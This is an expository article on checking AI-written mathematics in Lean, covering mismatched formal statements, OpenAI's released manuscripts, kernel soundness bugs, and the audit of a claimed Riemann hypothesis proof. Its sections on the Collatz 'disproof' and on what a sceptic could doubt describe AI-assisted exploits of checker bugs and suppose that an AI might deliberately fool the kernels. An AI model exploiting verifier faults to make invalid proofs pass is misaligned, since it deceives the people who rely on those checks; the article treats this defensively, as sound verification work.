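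He thinks the existence of Axiom's proof is by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. Many mistakes would have made the proof impossible. For example, if the library had incorrectly defined the Monster, the largest sporadic group, the real Monster would be missing from the list, and nobody could prove that the list was complete. But a successful proof is weaker evidence against mistakes that make the list too long. If one entry were defined so loosely that it covered extra groups, the list would still include every finite simple group, and the proof might even be easier.

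### Problems solved in the wrong version

AlphaProof Nexus correctly proved two statements that differed from the original problems: the real-valued version of Green's Problem 57 and a variant of an Erdős problem that Erdős had not posed. In both cases, people found the difference by comparing the formal statement with its source, which Lean cannot do.

The Erdős statements came from a shared collection whose maintainers encourage users to report and fix incorrect formalizations, according to the *Formal Conjectures* page on Reservoir, Lean's package index. The miniF2F benchmark has had problems similar to CombiBench's. Reservoir lists a version of miniF2F that it describes as having corrections to the formal statements.

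An error in formalizing a benchmark problem can lower or raise a prover's score. A false formal statement can't be proved, so every prover loses that point. If the error instead makes the statement trivial, even a weak prover can solve it. The same prover may therefore score differently on the original benchmark and a corrected copy.

### OpenAI's October release

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company wrote that it was including Lean versions of many of the proofs and would add more as it obtained them.

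People have since given very different figures for how much of this release Lean has checked. Two days after the release, Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) reported that 162 manuscripts had a Lean proof of their main result. That is 22% of the manuscripts, or 44% of the problems if each of the 162 belongs to a different problem. On 10 October, Leech and colleagues reported 42%, apparently also of the problems.

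On 12 November, Buzzard wrote that around 45% of the 722 papers came with some Lean code, which would be about 325 papers, but he also wrote of 290 theorems with Lean code. The 45% is probably a share of the 372 problems and dates from before OpenAI added more code, because it is very close to the October figures. So 290 theorems is the better figure for mid-November.

Even that number overstates how many main results Lean has checked. For around 38 of the 290 theorems, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. Buzzard gives the example of paper 194, which claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in commutative algebra from 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is instead the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard calls an impressive achievement in itself. The Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) believes that the code for a paper on the homotopy hypothesis has the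 same gap.

OpenAI never claimed that the code for these papers proved their main theorems. Buzzard's impression is that the company published before some formalizations were complete and included the code it had. Still, a reader who learns only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code proves the main theorem.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within 24 hours, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported. None of the three had Lean code. A wrong sign broke an argument in one of them, and the other two relied on the same construction, according to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), a Chinese news report. Some of OpenAI's 14 revisions repaired proofs, while others corrected statements or clarified assumptions.

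The withdrawals therefore don't count against the papers that Lean has checked. But as of 10 October, according to Leech and colleagues, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the originals. A month later, Buzzard wrote that for many of the papers, people had still not worked through the four questions he recommends for a Lean repository. The first is whether the formal statement says what the original does. He had no reason to think that any of the papers would fail.

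### When the prose and the Lean proof differ

Many of OpenAI's results come as a prose paper and a Lean library. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that it is a mistake to treat the library as a check on the paper. It distinguishes two tasks that people call autoformalization.

Translating prose mathematics into Lean can mean two different tasks. In the first, the user already has a correct formal statement and a prose proof, and asks a model to turn the proof into Lean. The model succeeds if Lean accepts the result. In the second, the user wants a faithful translation of a whole text, in which every definition, statement and argument keeps its meaning. Success at the first task doesn't show that the prose proof is correct, because the model can replace a bad argument with a good one.

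They tested this with the theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. Their deliberately wrong proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, whereas the original expression equals 1. The correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1). They asked ChatGPT to write the wrong proof in Lean, and it returned a proof with the correct factors. Lean accepted this proof, although the prose proof was wrong.

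Their main example is OpenAI's proof that a fluid can break down under the Navier–Stokes equations. One lemma in the prose concerns an operation N⁻¹, which undoes a kind of differentiation. Both versions bound the result's derivatives up to order m using derivatives of the input F, but they need different numbers of them:

```
prose:  size of N⁻¹F up to order m  ≤  C · size of F up to order m + 4
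Lean:   size of N⁻¹F up to order m  ≤  K · size of F up to order m + 5
```

Here C and K are constants that may depend on m. The Lean estimate is weaker because it needs control of one more derivative. Both proofs split F into waves and add up a bound for each frequency k. In the prose proof the terms shrink like 1/|k|³, which is enough for the sum to be finite, while the Lean proof makes them shrink like 1/|k|⁴, which requires the extra derivative.

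A second mismatch is in a bound on the pressure, which helps prove that two solutions of the equations must be the same. The Lean version derives its bound differently, using a standard inequality that brings in the derivative of the velocity, so the result contains a term that the prose version doesn't have.

These examples support what Bastounis and colleagues say about the prose, but neither casts doubt on the theorem. In the first example F is smooth, meaning it has derivatives of every order, so a proof can use a fifth extra derivative as easily as a fourth. The Lean library proves the final theorem using its own estimates. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows that the theorem is correct, and they say they make no claim about whether the prose proof is correct.

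Their objection therefore matters most to people who read the prose. The 165-page paper could contain an error that the Lean proof avoids, and a mathematician who borrowed that step for other work would be relying on something Lean had not checked, so referees still have to read the paper as they would any other. Someone who only wants to know whether a fluid can break down in this way has to compare the final Lean statement with the Clay Institute's description, and neither of the mismatches concerns that statement.

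### Is faithful translation impossible?

Bastounis and colleagues go further and argue that faithful translation is harder than any computational problem. They imagine a textbook in which n is the smallest natural number for which a certain equation has no solution in natural numbers, r = 1/(n + 1), and the claim is that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but if the equation has a solution for every natural number n, the textbook's n and r don't exist.

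A model can get such a passage past Lean anyway. A shortened version of their example, with the equation x + y = n, looks like this:

```
noncomputable def n₀ : ℕ := sInf {n | ∀ x y : ℕ, x + y ≠ n}
noncomputable def r : ℚ := 1 / (n₀ + 1)
theorem square : (r + 1)^2 = r^2 + 2*r + 1 := by ring
```

The equation always has the solution x = n, y = 0, so the set in the first line is empty and has no smallest member. Mathlib's `sInf` returns 0 for an empty set. This makes r equal to 1, and Lean accepts the theorem even though the textbook's number doesn't exist.

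To translate such passages faithfully, a translator has to know whether n exists. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide this for every polynomial equation with nine or more unknowns besides n. This would hold even if the algorithm could solve the halting problem, which asks whether a given computer program will ever stop. (Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can solve this for all programs.) An algorithm with that ability could test n = 0, 1, 2 and so on until it found a suitable n, but the search would never end if none existed.

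They then add alternating layers of "for every" and "there exists" to the definition. Each layer moves the problem one level up a standard hierarchy of difficulty, so a translator that could handle all such definitions would have to solve problems at every level. They use "any computational problem" to mean any problem at a finite level of this hierarchy.

The theorem applies to a translator that must translate every possible text correctly. It doesn't show that any particular translation is wrong, or that ordinary papers often contain such definitions. For x + y = n, one line of algebra answers the question. No algorithm can decide the truth of every statement about whole numbers either, but people and programs still prove many of them.

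A translator can also leave open whether n exists. Another Mathlib function, `Nat.find`, returns the smallest number with a property only if the user supplies a proof that such a number exists. Using it makes the textbook's unstated assumption explicit, and someone then has to prove it. Or the translator can ask the author. *PaperFormalizer* (Blanchet, 2026) describes a tool that stops to ask whenever a statement has more than one reading.

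### How often translations go wrong

Actual projects are better evidence of the risk than the theorem is. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations in about 500,000 lines. Lean users soon found serious faults. Bastounis and colleagues quote Jack McCarthy, who examined a book in which Meta reported having formalized 56% of the target statements. He couldn't find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent looked at the algebraic geometry text and found that the system had proved only results already in Mathlib.

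These comments concern individual books, so they don't give an error rate for the whole library. But they show that a large project can compile while much of its content is wrong. Meta had tried to prevent this by checking whether the translations were faithful, but it relied mainly on other AI models to do so.

*Paper2Lean* (Liang, 2026) reports a more careful attempt with 20 research papers on mathematical optimization. AI agents turned each paper into a Lean project, and all 20 projects compiled without a `sorry`. People then reviewed the projects and repaired statements that had compiled even though their meaning had changed. The corrected collection has 494 files and 110,910 lines, and a final audit found no unresolved discrepancies.

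### Ways to check a statement

The simplest precaution is to use definitions that other people have already vetted. Neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adjusted Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis to suit their proof. Stating the quasi-Riemann hypothesis took only a few new lines on top of Mathlib's zeta function. This precaution helps less with the Hodge conjecture until someone adds the missing definitions to Mathlib.

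Developers can also publish a challenge file, which contains the statement and the definitions it needs, with `sorry` in place of the proof. Readers check this short file, and a program called Comparator confirms that the full library proves the same statement. OpenAI's repository has a folder of such files. Readers can see from the one for paper 194 that the code proves Corollary 5.4 instead of Lech's conjecture, but only if they compare the file with the paper.

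For an earlier release of ten results, OpenAI listed the name, file and axioms of each main Lean theorem. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that an auditor therefore had twelve statements to read instead of 249 pages. OpenAI labelled the release "agent-reviewed", and peer review had not yet begun.

Developers can also test new definitions on known facts, as Google DeepMind did with the first terms of integer sequences. For the sporadic groups, they could prove that each has the right number of elements, which is 7,920 for the smallest. A wrong definition could still pass, but the test would reveal many mistakes without anyone reading thousands of lines.

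AI models can help find mismatches. Bastounis and colleagues asked ChatGPT about the two Navier–Stokes passages, and it described each discrepancy in a little over three minutes. But they had already told it where to look, and found checking its answers by hand delicate and very time-consuming. Jiang and colleagues discuss FormalAlign, a model trained to score how well a formal statement matches an informal one. They think such scores may reduce reviewers' work but can't establish that two statements mean the same thing.

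Experts therefore still have to make the final comparison. For AutoformBench, a set of 341 tasks from 24 advanced mathematical sources, mathematicians with experience in Lean wrote and audited every target statement and left only the proofs to AI agents. *AutoformBench* (Cabannes, 2026) reports that the agents' success depended less on the field of mathematics than on whether they could build the definitions and lemmas missing from the library. In Meta's textbook project, which Cabannes had also worked on, models did most of the checking.

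With Blanchet's tool, a paper's author makes every decision that might change what the paper claims, because only the author knows what a statement is meant to say. No person wrote OpenAI's October papers, so an auditor has no author to ask. For a famous problem, the auditor can go back to the person who posed it or to the literature. For an intermediate lemma that a model introduced for its own proof, the auditor has only the paper's wording.

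## Can the checker be trusted?

Once experts agree that a formal statement is the right one, they rely on software to check the proof. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis was 17 million lines that nobody had read, and the people assessing it knew that Lean's kernel had accepted a false theorem four months earlier. The Lean and Mathlib communities still declared full confidence in the proof within a day. To judge whether they were right, we need to know what could go wrong when Lean checks a proof, and which of those errors outsiders could check for in more than one way.

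### The trusted base

The trusted base is everything that must be right for an accepted proof to be valid. Its lowest layer is the logic. In 1901 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in the loose set theory of his day, and mathematicians removed it in two ways, as Hales recounts. Ernst Zermelo wrote axioms that restrict which sets exist. Russell invented type theory, in which the paradoxical set is a syntax error. Most mathematicians now rely on ZFC, a set theory that grew out of Zermelo's axioms, while Lean uses a type theory.

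Werner and Carneiro showed that Lean's logic is equiconsistent with ZFC plus infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sizes too large to reach from smaller ones by the usual operations on sets. This means that a contradiction in either system would produce one in the other.

Two equiconsistent systems can still prove contradictory statements. For example, adding the continuum hypothesis to ZFC and adding its negation produce equiconsistent systems, but the first proves a statement that the second refutes. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) shows that Lean and the extended set theory prove exactly the same formulas of second-order arithmetic, the language of whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. The Riemann hypothesis has an equivalent in this language, so someone who trusts the set theory can also trust Lean's logic about it.

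Besides the logic, a reader has to trust the axioms a proof uses, which `#print axioms` lists, and the kernel, the program that checks the proof. The official kernel is written in C++ and, like any program, can have bugs. A bug that lets it accept an invalid proof is called a soundness bug. A single one can make every statement provable, because any statement follows from a proof of `False`, Lean's name for a contradiction.

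The kernel needs a compiler to turn it into machine code, a runtime to manage its memory, a library for arithmetic with large numbers, and a working computer. People have found faults in these layers. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, by the programmer kirancodes, reports a test that fed random data to a file-compression program with a correctness proof in Lean. The test exposed a memory error in Lean's runtime, which the proof didn't cover. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) uses another fault outside the kernel to make a nonsensical proof look checked in Lean 4.33.1 and earlier versions.

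A Lean file can also interfere with its own checking. Users can write their own tactics, which are programs that run in the same process as the kernel while Lean compiles the file. A hostile tactic could alter the kernel's memory. The Lean Language Reference therefore recommends different checks for different authors. If the author is honest, the editor's tick marks are enough for everyday use. For a proof that might be hostile, which includes any unreviewed AI proof, the manual recommends Comparator, the program that matches a library against a challenge file.

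Comparator runs the untrusted code inside a sandbox, which restricts what the code can do to the rest of the computer. It then exports the finished proof as plain data for a kernel to check. Its documentation on Reservoir lists what the user still has to assume, including that the sandbox has no security holes, that the user isn't running Comparator with administrator rights, and that Lean's kernel is correct. Users can weaken the last assumption by switching on nanoda, a kernel that Chris Bailey wrote independently in Rust, so that only one of the two kernels has to be correct.

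### A "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture concerns a process that starts with a positive whole number and repeatedly halves it if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd. Starting from 6, the process gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1, and extensive computer searches have found no exception.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean repository, produced with AI assistance, that appeared to disprove it. The code contained no `sorry`. Lean's kernel accepted the proof, and so did a week-old version of nanoda.

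Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, explained the failure a week later in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). When a user defines certain complicated types, the kernel rewrites the definition in a simpler form. In rare cases this rewriting dropped part of the definition, so the kernel never checked that part, and Kumar's proof had an invalid expression there. Lean's front end catches such expressions, so an ordinary Lean file could not have triggered the bug. Kumar's proof used a program to send the definition straight to the kernel, bypassing the front end.

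On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the repository to a short proof of `False` and reported it. The proof did not involve Collatz sequences, and the same trick would also have proved the Collatz conjecture. Lean's developers proposed a fix an hour after the report. Joachim Breitner, who works at the Lean FRO, reviewed the fix, and a corrected version of Lean came out the same day.

Nanoda did check the spot that Lean's kernel had missed, but the old version failed to check a name elsewhere, and this unrelated fault let the hidden expression through. Jeremy Chen had reported this fault, and nanoda's developers had fixed it a week before Gopinathan's report, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof. The Lean 4.32.2 release notes (2026) warned that the kernel fault also affected Comparator, and urged anyone who handles hostile proofs to update nanoda along with Lean.

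It is still unclear how one proof came to exploit two unrelated faults. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner suggested that both faults surfaced in the same month because models had become strong enough to find them.

Other discoveries that summer fit Breitner's explanation. According to the Lean 4.32.1 release notes (2026), Patrick Hulin had found a different soundness bug with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's developers fixed it on 22 July, three days before Kumar's release. After the Collatz episode, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI searched the kernel with an AI system specialized in cybersecurity and found several more mistakes. The Lean 4.33.0 release notes (2026), from 10 August, list five soundness bugs and a possible sixth, counting Hulin's and Kumar's. Most can be exploited only if hostile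 code runs alongside the kernel. Two, including Kumar's, can still be exploited after the export and could fool Comparator when it runs without a second kernel.

People had requested all of these attacks. Breitner (2026), who wrote about the period in December in *Riemann con leche*, had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without an explicit request, only publicity stunts made to look as if one had.

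### What a second checker adds

The usual argument for running several kernels is that disagreement between them exposes bugs that no single kernel would catch, as a Lean presentation from June 2026 puts it. The Collatz proof fits this argument poorly because the two kernels agreed and were both wrong.

Suppose that each of two checkers accepts a bad proof once in 10,000 times. The chance that both accept the same bad proof is:

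```
P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first failed)
```

If the checkers fail independently, the second factor is also 1 in 10,000, and both fail once in 100 million times. Independence is a fair assumption for accidental mistakes, because nothing steers a wrongly applied lemma toward a gap in one checker, let alone toward matching gaps in two checkers written by different people.

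Kernels that share code don't fail independently. Mario Carneiro's lean4lean, a third kernel, copied the official kernel's treatment of these type definitions, so it had the same fault. For this kind of bad proof the second factor was 1, because lean4lean would have accepted any that the official kernel accepted.

An attacker breaks the independence in another way, by looking for a proof that exploits faults in both checkers. The attack depends on whether both have faults the attacker can find at the same time, not on how often each fails by accident. If each kernel has a 5% chance of such a fault on a given day, and the faults are unrelated, the chance that both are open to attack is 1 in 400. On such a day the attack always works. A third such kernel lowers the chance to 1 in 8,000, so more checkers help against an attacker, but much less than the calculation for honest mistakes implies.

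Old versions of a checker are especially vulnerable because reports of their bugs are public. After the episode, the developers set Comparator's online version to run nanoda by default and began tracking nanoda's updates daily. They also added the exploit to the tests in the Lean Kernel Arena, which included 36 checkers by December.

### Paulson's objection to big kernels and stored proofs

Lawrence Paulson, the Cambridge computer scientist who developed the proof assistant Isabelle, thinks Lean's design makes this kind of trouble more likely. He made two complaints in a blog post five days after Kumar's release (Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*).

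He thinks Lean's kernel does too much. In set theory and simpler type theories, users derive recursive functions and recursively defined types from a handful of principles. The derivations are laborious, but they happen outside the kernel, so a mistake in one can't introduce a contradiction. Lean's kernel has rules for such types built in, and the Collatz fault was in the code for those rules.

Paulson also sees no need for Lean to store proof terms. Isabelle follows a design by Robin Milner called LCF, in which theorems are a protected type of data. Only the kernel can create a theorem, and only by applying a rule of inference to existing theorems. Every theorem must therefore have a proof, so the program can discard the proof itself. Earlier in the year, he had pointed out that Lean doesn't use the contents of the stored terms anyway, since it treats all proofs of a statement as equal (Paulson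 (2026), in *Why not just use Lean?*).

Supporters of proof terms reply that an independent checker can examine the terms. Paulson compares this to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown, only to find that the spare doesn't start either. He knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel missed.

Two days later, de Moura reported that Nanoda, an independent checker, had caught every one of the mistakes that Selsam had found in the official kernel. These were deliberate tests, so Paulson may still be right that no independent checker has ever exposed a false theorem that mathematicians believed. He is certainly right that independent checking takes a lot of computing resources. The exported proof of the Riemann hypothesis takes up 61.6 gigabytes, and checking it with Comparator takes roughly 100 gigabytes of memory.

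De Moura's main reason for keeping proof terms is that they let the kernel check a proof in isolation. Some people had proposed restricting the programs that Lean files can run, to prevent attacks like Kumar's. De Moura calls this misguided, because an attacker could still tamper with memory or write Lean's compiled files directly. The kernel has to reject bad terms by itself, in a separate process, whatever produced them. It can do this because a proof term is data that one program can pass to another.

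Paulson, who prefers the LCF design, acknowledged in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (2022) that an LCF system produces no certificate for others to check, so a sceptic has to trust its kernel. That matters little when the proof's author is a colleague. But when an AI system writes millions of lines, people want to examine the result on their own computers without running the author's code beside the checker, and proof terms let them do so.

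De Moura's argument doesn't address the complaint about size, but Lean's developers seem to have taken it seriously. Arthur Adjedj is simplifying the rules that a kernel has to implement. In August, Breitner released a tool that builds any of Lean's recursively defined types out of five basic ones and proves that the result behaves as it should. Paulson had recommended much the same kind of work.

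### Kernels with consistency proofs

A proof can rule out kernel bugs that testing might miss. In October 2026, Lean began shipping with two kernels, con-leche and con-ron, that have such proofs (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*).

Breitner had started with a different plan. On 30 July, he asked Claude to modify nanoda so that it would justify each step of every check inside a small LCF-style system for set theory. This would have shown that particular proofs were sound without proving anything about the checker in general. After a few weeks the program could handle a good part of Mathlib, but it was too slow to be practical, and he gave it up.

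Con-leche is a kernel written in Lean itself. Claude wrote both the program and the proof of its consistency, under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that every collection of definitions and theorems that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. A model assigns a set to each type and a member of that set to each object of the type. Con-leche cannot accept a proof of `False`, because the model assigns `False` the empty set and the proof would have to correspond to a member of it.

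The model follows Carneiro's earlier model of Lean's type theory in ZFC with inaccessible cardinals. The proof assumes that this set theory is consistent. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency.

The theorem rules out the kind of programming mistake behind the Collatz episode and also addresses suspicions of a flaw in Lean's logic. This guarantee does not make checking slower. On Mathlib, con-leche executes about 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel and finishes in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

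But the theorem covers only con-leche's source code. Running that code also depends on Lean's compiler and runtime, and nobody has proved either correct. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then used a tool called Aeneas to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows con-leche's algorithm. Rust's compiler and runtime are also unproved, but they are unlikely to have the same bug as Lean's, so if a bug makes one checker accept a bad proof, the other will probably reject it.

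This is somewhat circular, because Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's consistency proof. A soundness bug in the official kernel could in principle have let through a faulty proof about con-leche. Even then, con-leche would accept a false theorem only if it had a bug of its own that the theorem happened to exploit. The consistency proof also depends on Aeneas representing the Rust program faithfully.

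Lean now also ships with nanoda and lean4lean. The command `lake check --paranoid` exports a project and checks it with the official kernel, a hardened variant of it that stops when it detects corrupted memory, and all four additional kernels. Carneiro has been working for years on a consistency proof for lean4lean. In August the proof didn't yet cover the kind of type definition behind the Collatz fault, and de Moura says that finishing that part would have exposed the bug. In December Breitner passed on rumours that an AI system had completed the underlying theory, but nobody had published it.

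### Certifying the Riemann hypothesis

On Friday 20 November, when the new kernels were five weeks old, their biggest test came: Alpöge posted a four-page note and a Lean archive in 14 parts. The note sketches where the argument came from and how it developed after 6 October. He had decided not to post a prose version after letting one grow past 250,000 pages, and he wrote that he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics in his proof.

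Alpöge's employer, Anthropic, had gone public the day before. He called the timing horrible and said the cynical explanation for it was false. Anyone with a big enough computer could download the archive and check the theorem without taking his word for it.

Eight days earlier, on Xena, Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any Lean repository, especially one written by AI. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarizes them:

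1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it rely on a bug in Lean's kernel?

In their joint statement, the Lean and Mathlib communities answer them in the same order. Most of the evidence comes from a log that Andrew Sutherland, a number theorist at MIT, kept while he ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

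Mathlib defines the Riemann hypothesis in two lines of Lean, under the name `RiemannHypothesis`. The definition states that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The negative even numbers are the "trivial" zeros, which the hypothesis has always left out. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one there and the definition excludes that point.

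The journal article *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described the formal statement 16 months before Alpöge's release. It also described a formal proof of Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions.

A consequence of the proof gives further support. In 1984 Guy Robin showed that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to an inequality about σ(n), the sum of the divisors of n:

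```
σ(n) < e^γ · n · log log n    for every n > 5040
```

Here γ is Euler's constant and e^γ is about 1.781. For n = 10,080, the divisors add up to 39,312 and the right-hand side is about 39,877. According to Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), people combined Alpöge's library with an existing formalization to derive this inequality in Lean, and the result passed a full run of Comparator. The inequality doesn't mention the zeta function, and a badly wrong definition of that function would probably have blocked the derivation.

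Very large formal libraries are hard to compile. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory trying to compile it. He refused to vouch for anything until he had seen the code compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Sutherland compiled all 175,187 of Alpöge's files without an error by 16:43 UTC on the day of the release. He also compared his copy of Mathlib with the official one, since an altered copy could have changed the definition of the hypothesis. All 8,322 Mathlib files matched byte for byte, as did 378 files from other libraries that Mathlib needs. By the next day, dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. A later build in a sandbox without network access produced the same export.

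Lean users can define their own notation, so a line that reads `RiemannHypothesis` could in principle refer to something else. The community therefore wrote a challenge file that imports only Mathlib and states the five main theorems, including the Riemann hypothesis and the corresponding statement for all Dirichlet L-functions. Two separate programs, Comparator and a comparison mode of con-leche, confirmed that the library proves the same statements.

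Sutherland's audit found that these theorems depend only on the three standard axioms. This matters because a hidden axiom could have assumed the conclusion. He also counted every axiom in the environment, used or not, and all 15 came from Lean's own core.

**The kernels.** The table shows how matters stood in Sutherland's log at 22:05 UTC on 20 November.

| Checker | What it checked | Result | Time |
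|---|---|---|---|
| Lean's kernel | Every file in turn | Accepted all 175,187 | Finished about 18:17 UTC |
| nanoda | Full export | Accepted | 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| con-leche, latest version | Full export | Accepted 1,468,418 declarations | 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| lean4lean | Every file in turn | Accepted all 175,187 | Finished about 21:55 UTC |
| Lean's kernel, default and hardened | Full export | Still running | No verdict yet |
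| Comparator | Full procedure | Still running | Statements and axioms had passed |
| con-leche and con-ron, as shipped with Lean 4.36.0 | Full export | Declined | – |
| lean4lean, as shipped with Lean 4.36.0 | – | Not applicable | – |

No checker rejected anything. Lean4lean stopped at its default step limit on five files with heavy calculations, and accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. The shipped versions of con-leche and con-ron didn't support one type that the proof uses, so they declined the proof without determining whether it was valid. The shipped lean4lean couldn't read files from the older version of Lean that Alpöge had used.

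The joint statement appeared at 13:55 UTC the next day, after con-ron had also accepted the proof. It lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the exported proof. But Maier reports that the official kernel was still checking the full export on the morning of 22 November, as was Comparator. The communities may have meant the file-by-file check, which the official kernel had finished on the first day. Buzzard said he was waiting for Comparator.

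Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, repeated the work on his university's servers, using the archive Alpöge had posted. By 21 November he had compiled every file, confirmed the axioms, passed every file through Lean's kernel and run nanoda on the export, all without an error. He records these results on a web page that also links to other people's checks (Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*).

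He also finished a full Comparator run on a much shorter version of the proof, which Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted on 25 November. It proves the same five statements in 794 files. After five hours, Comparator had confirmed the statements, and all six kernels had accepted the proof: Lean's default and hardened kernels, nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. Waterloo's computers didn't allow the sandbox, but Sutherland ran the same check in a sandbox and got the same result.

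### What a sceptic could still doubt

If the axioms of ZFC set theory with inaccessible cardinals are inconsistent, a proof in Lean shows nothing, and con-leche's guarantee fails too. Logicians have studied these axioms for about a century without finding a contradiction. Nearly every mathematician already accepts ZFC, so only the inaccessible cardinals would be an extra assumption.

An accidental error is implausible after this many checks, because it would have to go undetected by kernels written in C++, Rust and Lean, run on different people's computers. A fault in the program that exports proofs would affect several of the checks at once, but Lean's kernel and lean4lean also checked the compiled files directly.

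The remaining possibility is a deliberate exploit by Claude or a person, and there are some grounds for considering it. AI systems had already found kernel bugs. Some of Alpöge's code uses tactics that skip Lean's front-end checks, as Kumar's proof did. The library was also built with Lean 4.33.1, which had the fix for the Collatz bug but still contained the fault that Ilunga used.

Such an exploit would need an undiscovered fault in the official kernel and another in nanoda. It would also have to defeat con-leche and con-ron, whose proofs leave only the compilers, the runtimes and other unproved parts open to attack. Sutherland built his copy of con-leche with Lean 4.36.0, which no longer had Ilunga's fault. The exploit would then have had to survive the rewrite by Sernau's team, which reduced the 17 million lines to 76,000. Nobody has found any sign of such an exploit. Sutherland told Scientific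 American that the chance of anything fishy was "approximately zero", and later checks have strengthened his case.

Most AI proofs don't get this much attention, and some are already too large for it. One Lean repository, for the general Courtade–Kumar theorem, has more than 50 million lines, and people have proposed libraries of over a billion. De Moura says the current way of running external kernels doesn't scale to developments of that size. His team is working on more compact exports and on checkers that recheck only what has changed.

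## How mathematicians and their institutions have responded

Mathematicians have traditionally accepted a major proof once enough experts had read it and found no mistakes. This procedure nearly failed long before AI systems could write proofs. In August 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, that no arrangement of equal-sized balls fills more than about 74% of space. The proof consisted of about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of code and data. The *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, gave it to a panel of twelve referees led by the Hungarian mathematician Gábor Fejes Tóth.

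In 2003 the panel reported that it was 99% certain of Hales's proof. The referees had found no serious error, but they could not vouch for all the computer calculations and were too exhausted to continue. The journal published the paper in 2005. To remove the remaining doubt, Hales had started a project in 2003 to write the whole argument in a form a computer could check. He and his collaborators finished in August 2014, sixteen years after he announced the proof.

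The Lean and Mathlib communities took one day to declare full confidence in Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Yates (2026) notes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians usually take months to check a significant proof. Alpöge released his proof in Lean, whereas Hales's team had to translate an existing argument by hand.

Fejes Tóth's panel had spent years with the text and understood the argument, but couldn't be sure it was right. The people who certified Alpöge's proof were sure of it, though hardly any of them could have explained how it worked. News Made Clear's *Lean community backs Anthropic mathematician’s Riemann hypothesis proof* (2026) accordingly treated explaining the argument and winning wider acceptance as separate tasks still to be done.

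### What two declarations ask for

By then, mathematicians had issued two public declarations about AI. The first, the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), grew out of a conference in the Netherlands in September 2025. A working group of 16 people drafted it over eight months and published it on 2 June 2026, before the largest AI results.

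The declaration leaves mathematicians free to use AI or not. Its objections concern AI's effect on the habits that make mathematics trustworthy. Models produce arguments that look right but aren't, and they return other people's ideas without citing them. Companies announce results in press releases before anyone can evaluate them. The declaration applies the first objection to formal proofs too, because a formalization can fail to match the mathematics that people had in mind.

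It makes specific requests, including these:

- Authors should add a section to each paper that discloses their use of AI, proof assistants and other software.
- They should supply formal proofs where this is feasible, to make reviewing easier.
- They should search actively for the earlier work behind an AI result, and say so in the paper if they can't attribute it satisfactorily.
- Credit and responsibility should stay with human authors.
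- Mathematical organizations should insist on peer-reviewed publication and hold AI results to standards that fit their risks. These might include formal verification and a human description of the central arguments.
- Companies that collaborate with mathematicians should meet the same standards as everyone else.

One rule the declaration offers as a possibility is to require a human description of a proof's central arguments. An organization that adopted this rule would reject an opaque proof even if every checker had accepted it.

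The International Mathematical Union (IMU), the field's worldwide body, endorsed the text, and thousands of people have signed it. Michael Harris, a Columbia University mathematician, wrote in Silicon Reckoner's *mathematics is not rational really* that the text had become something of a consensus by the union's congress in July. Harris belonged to the working group, so he is not neutral, but the IMU's endorsement supports his account.

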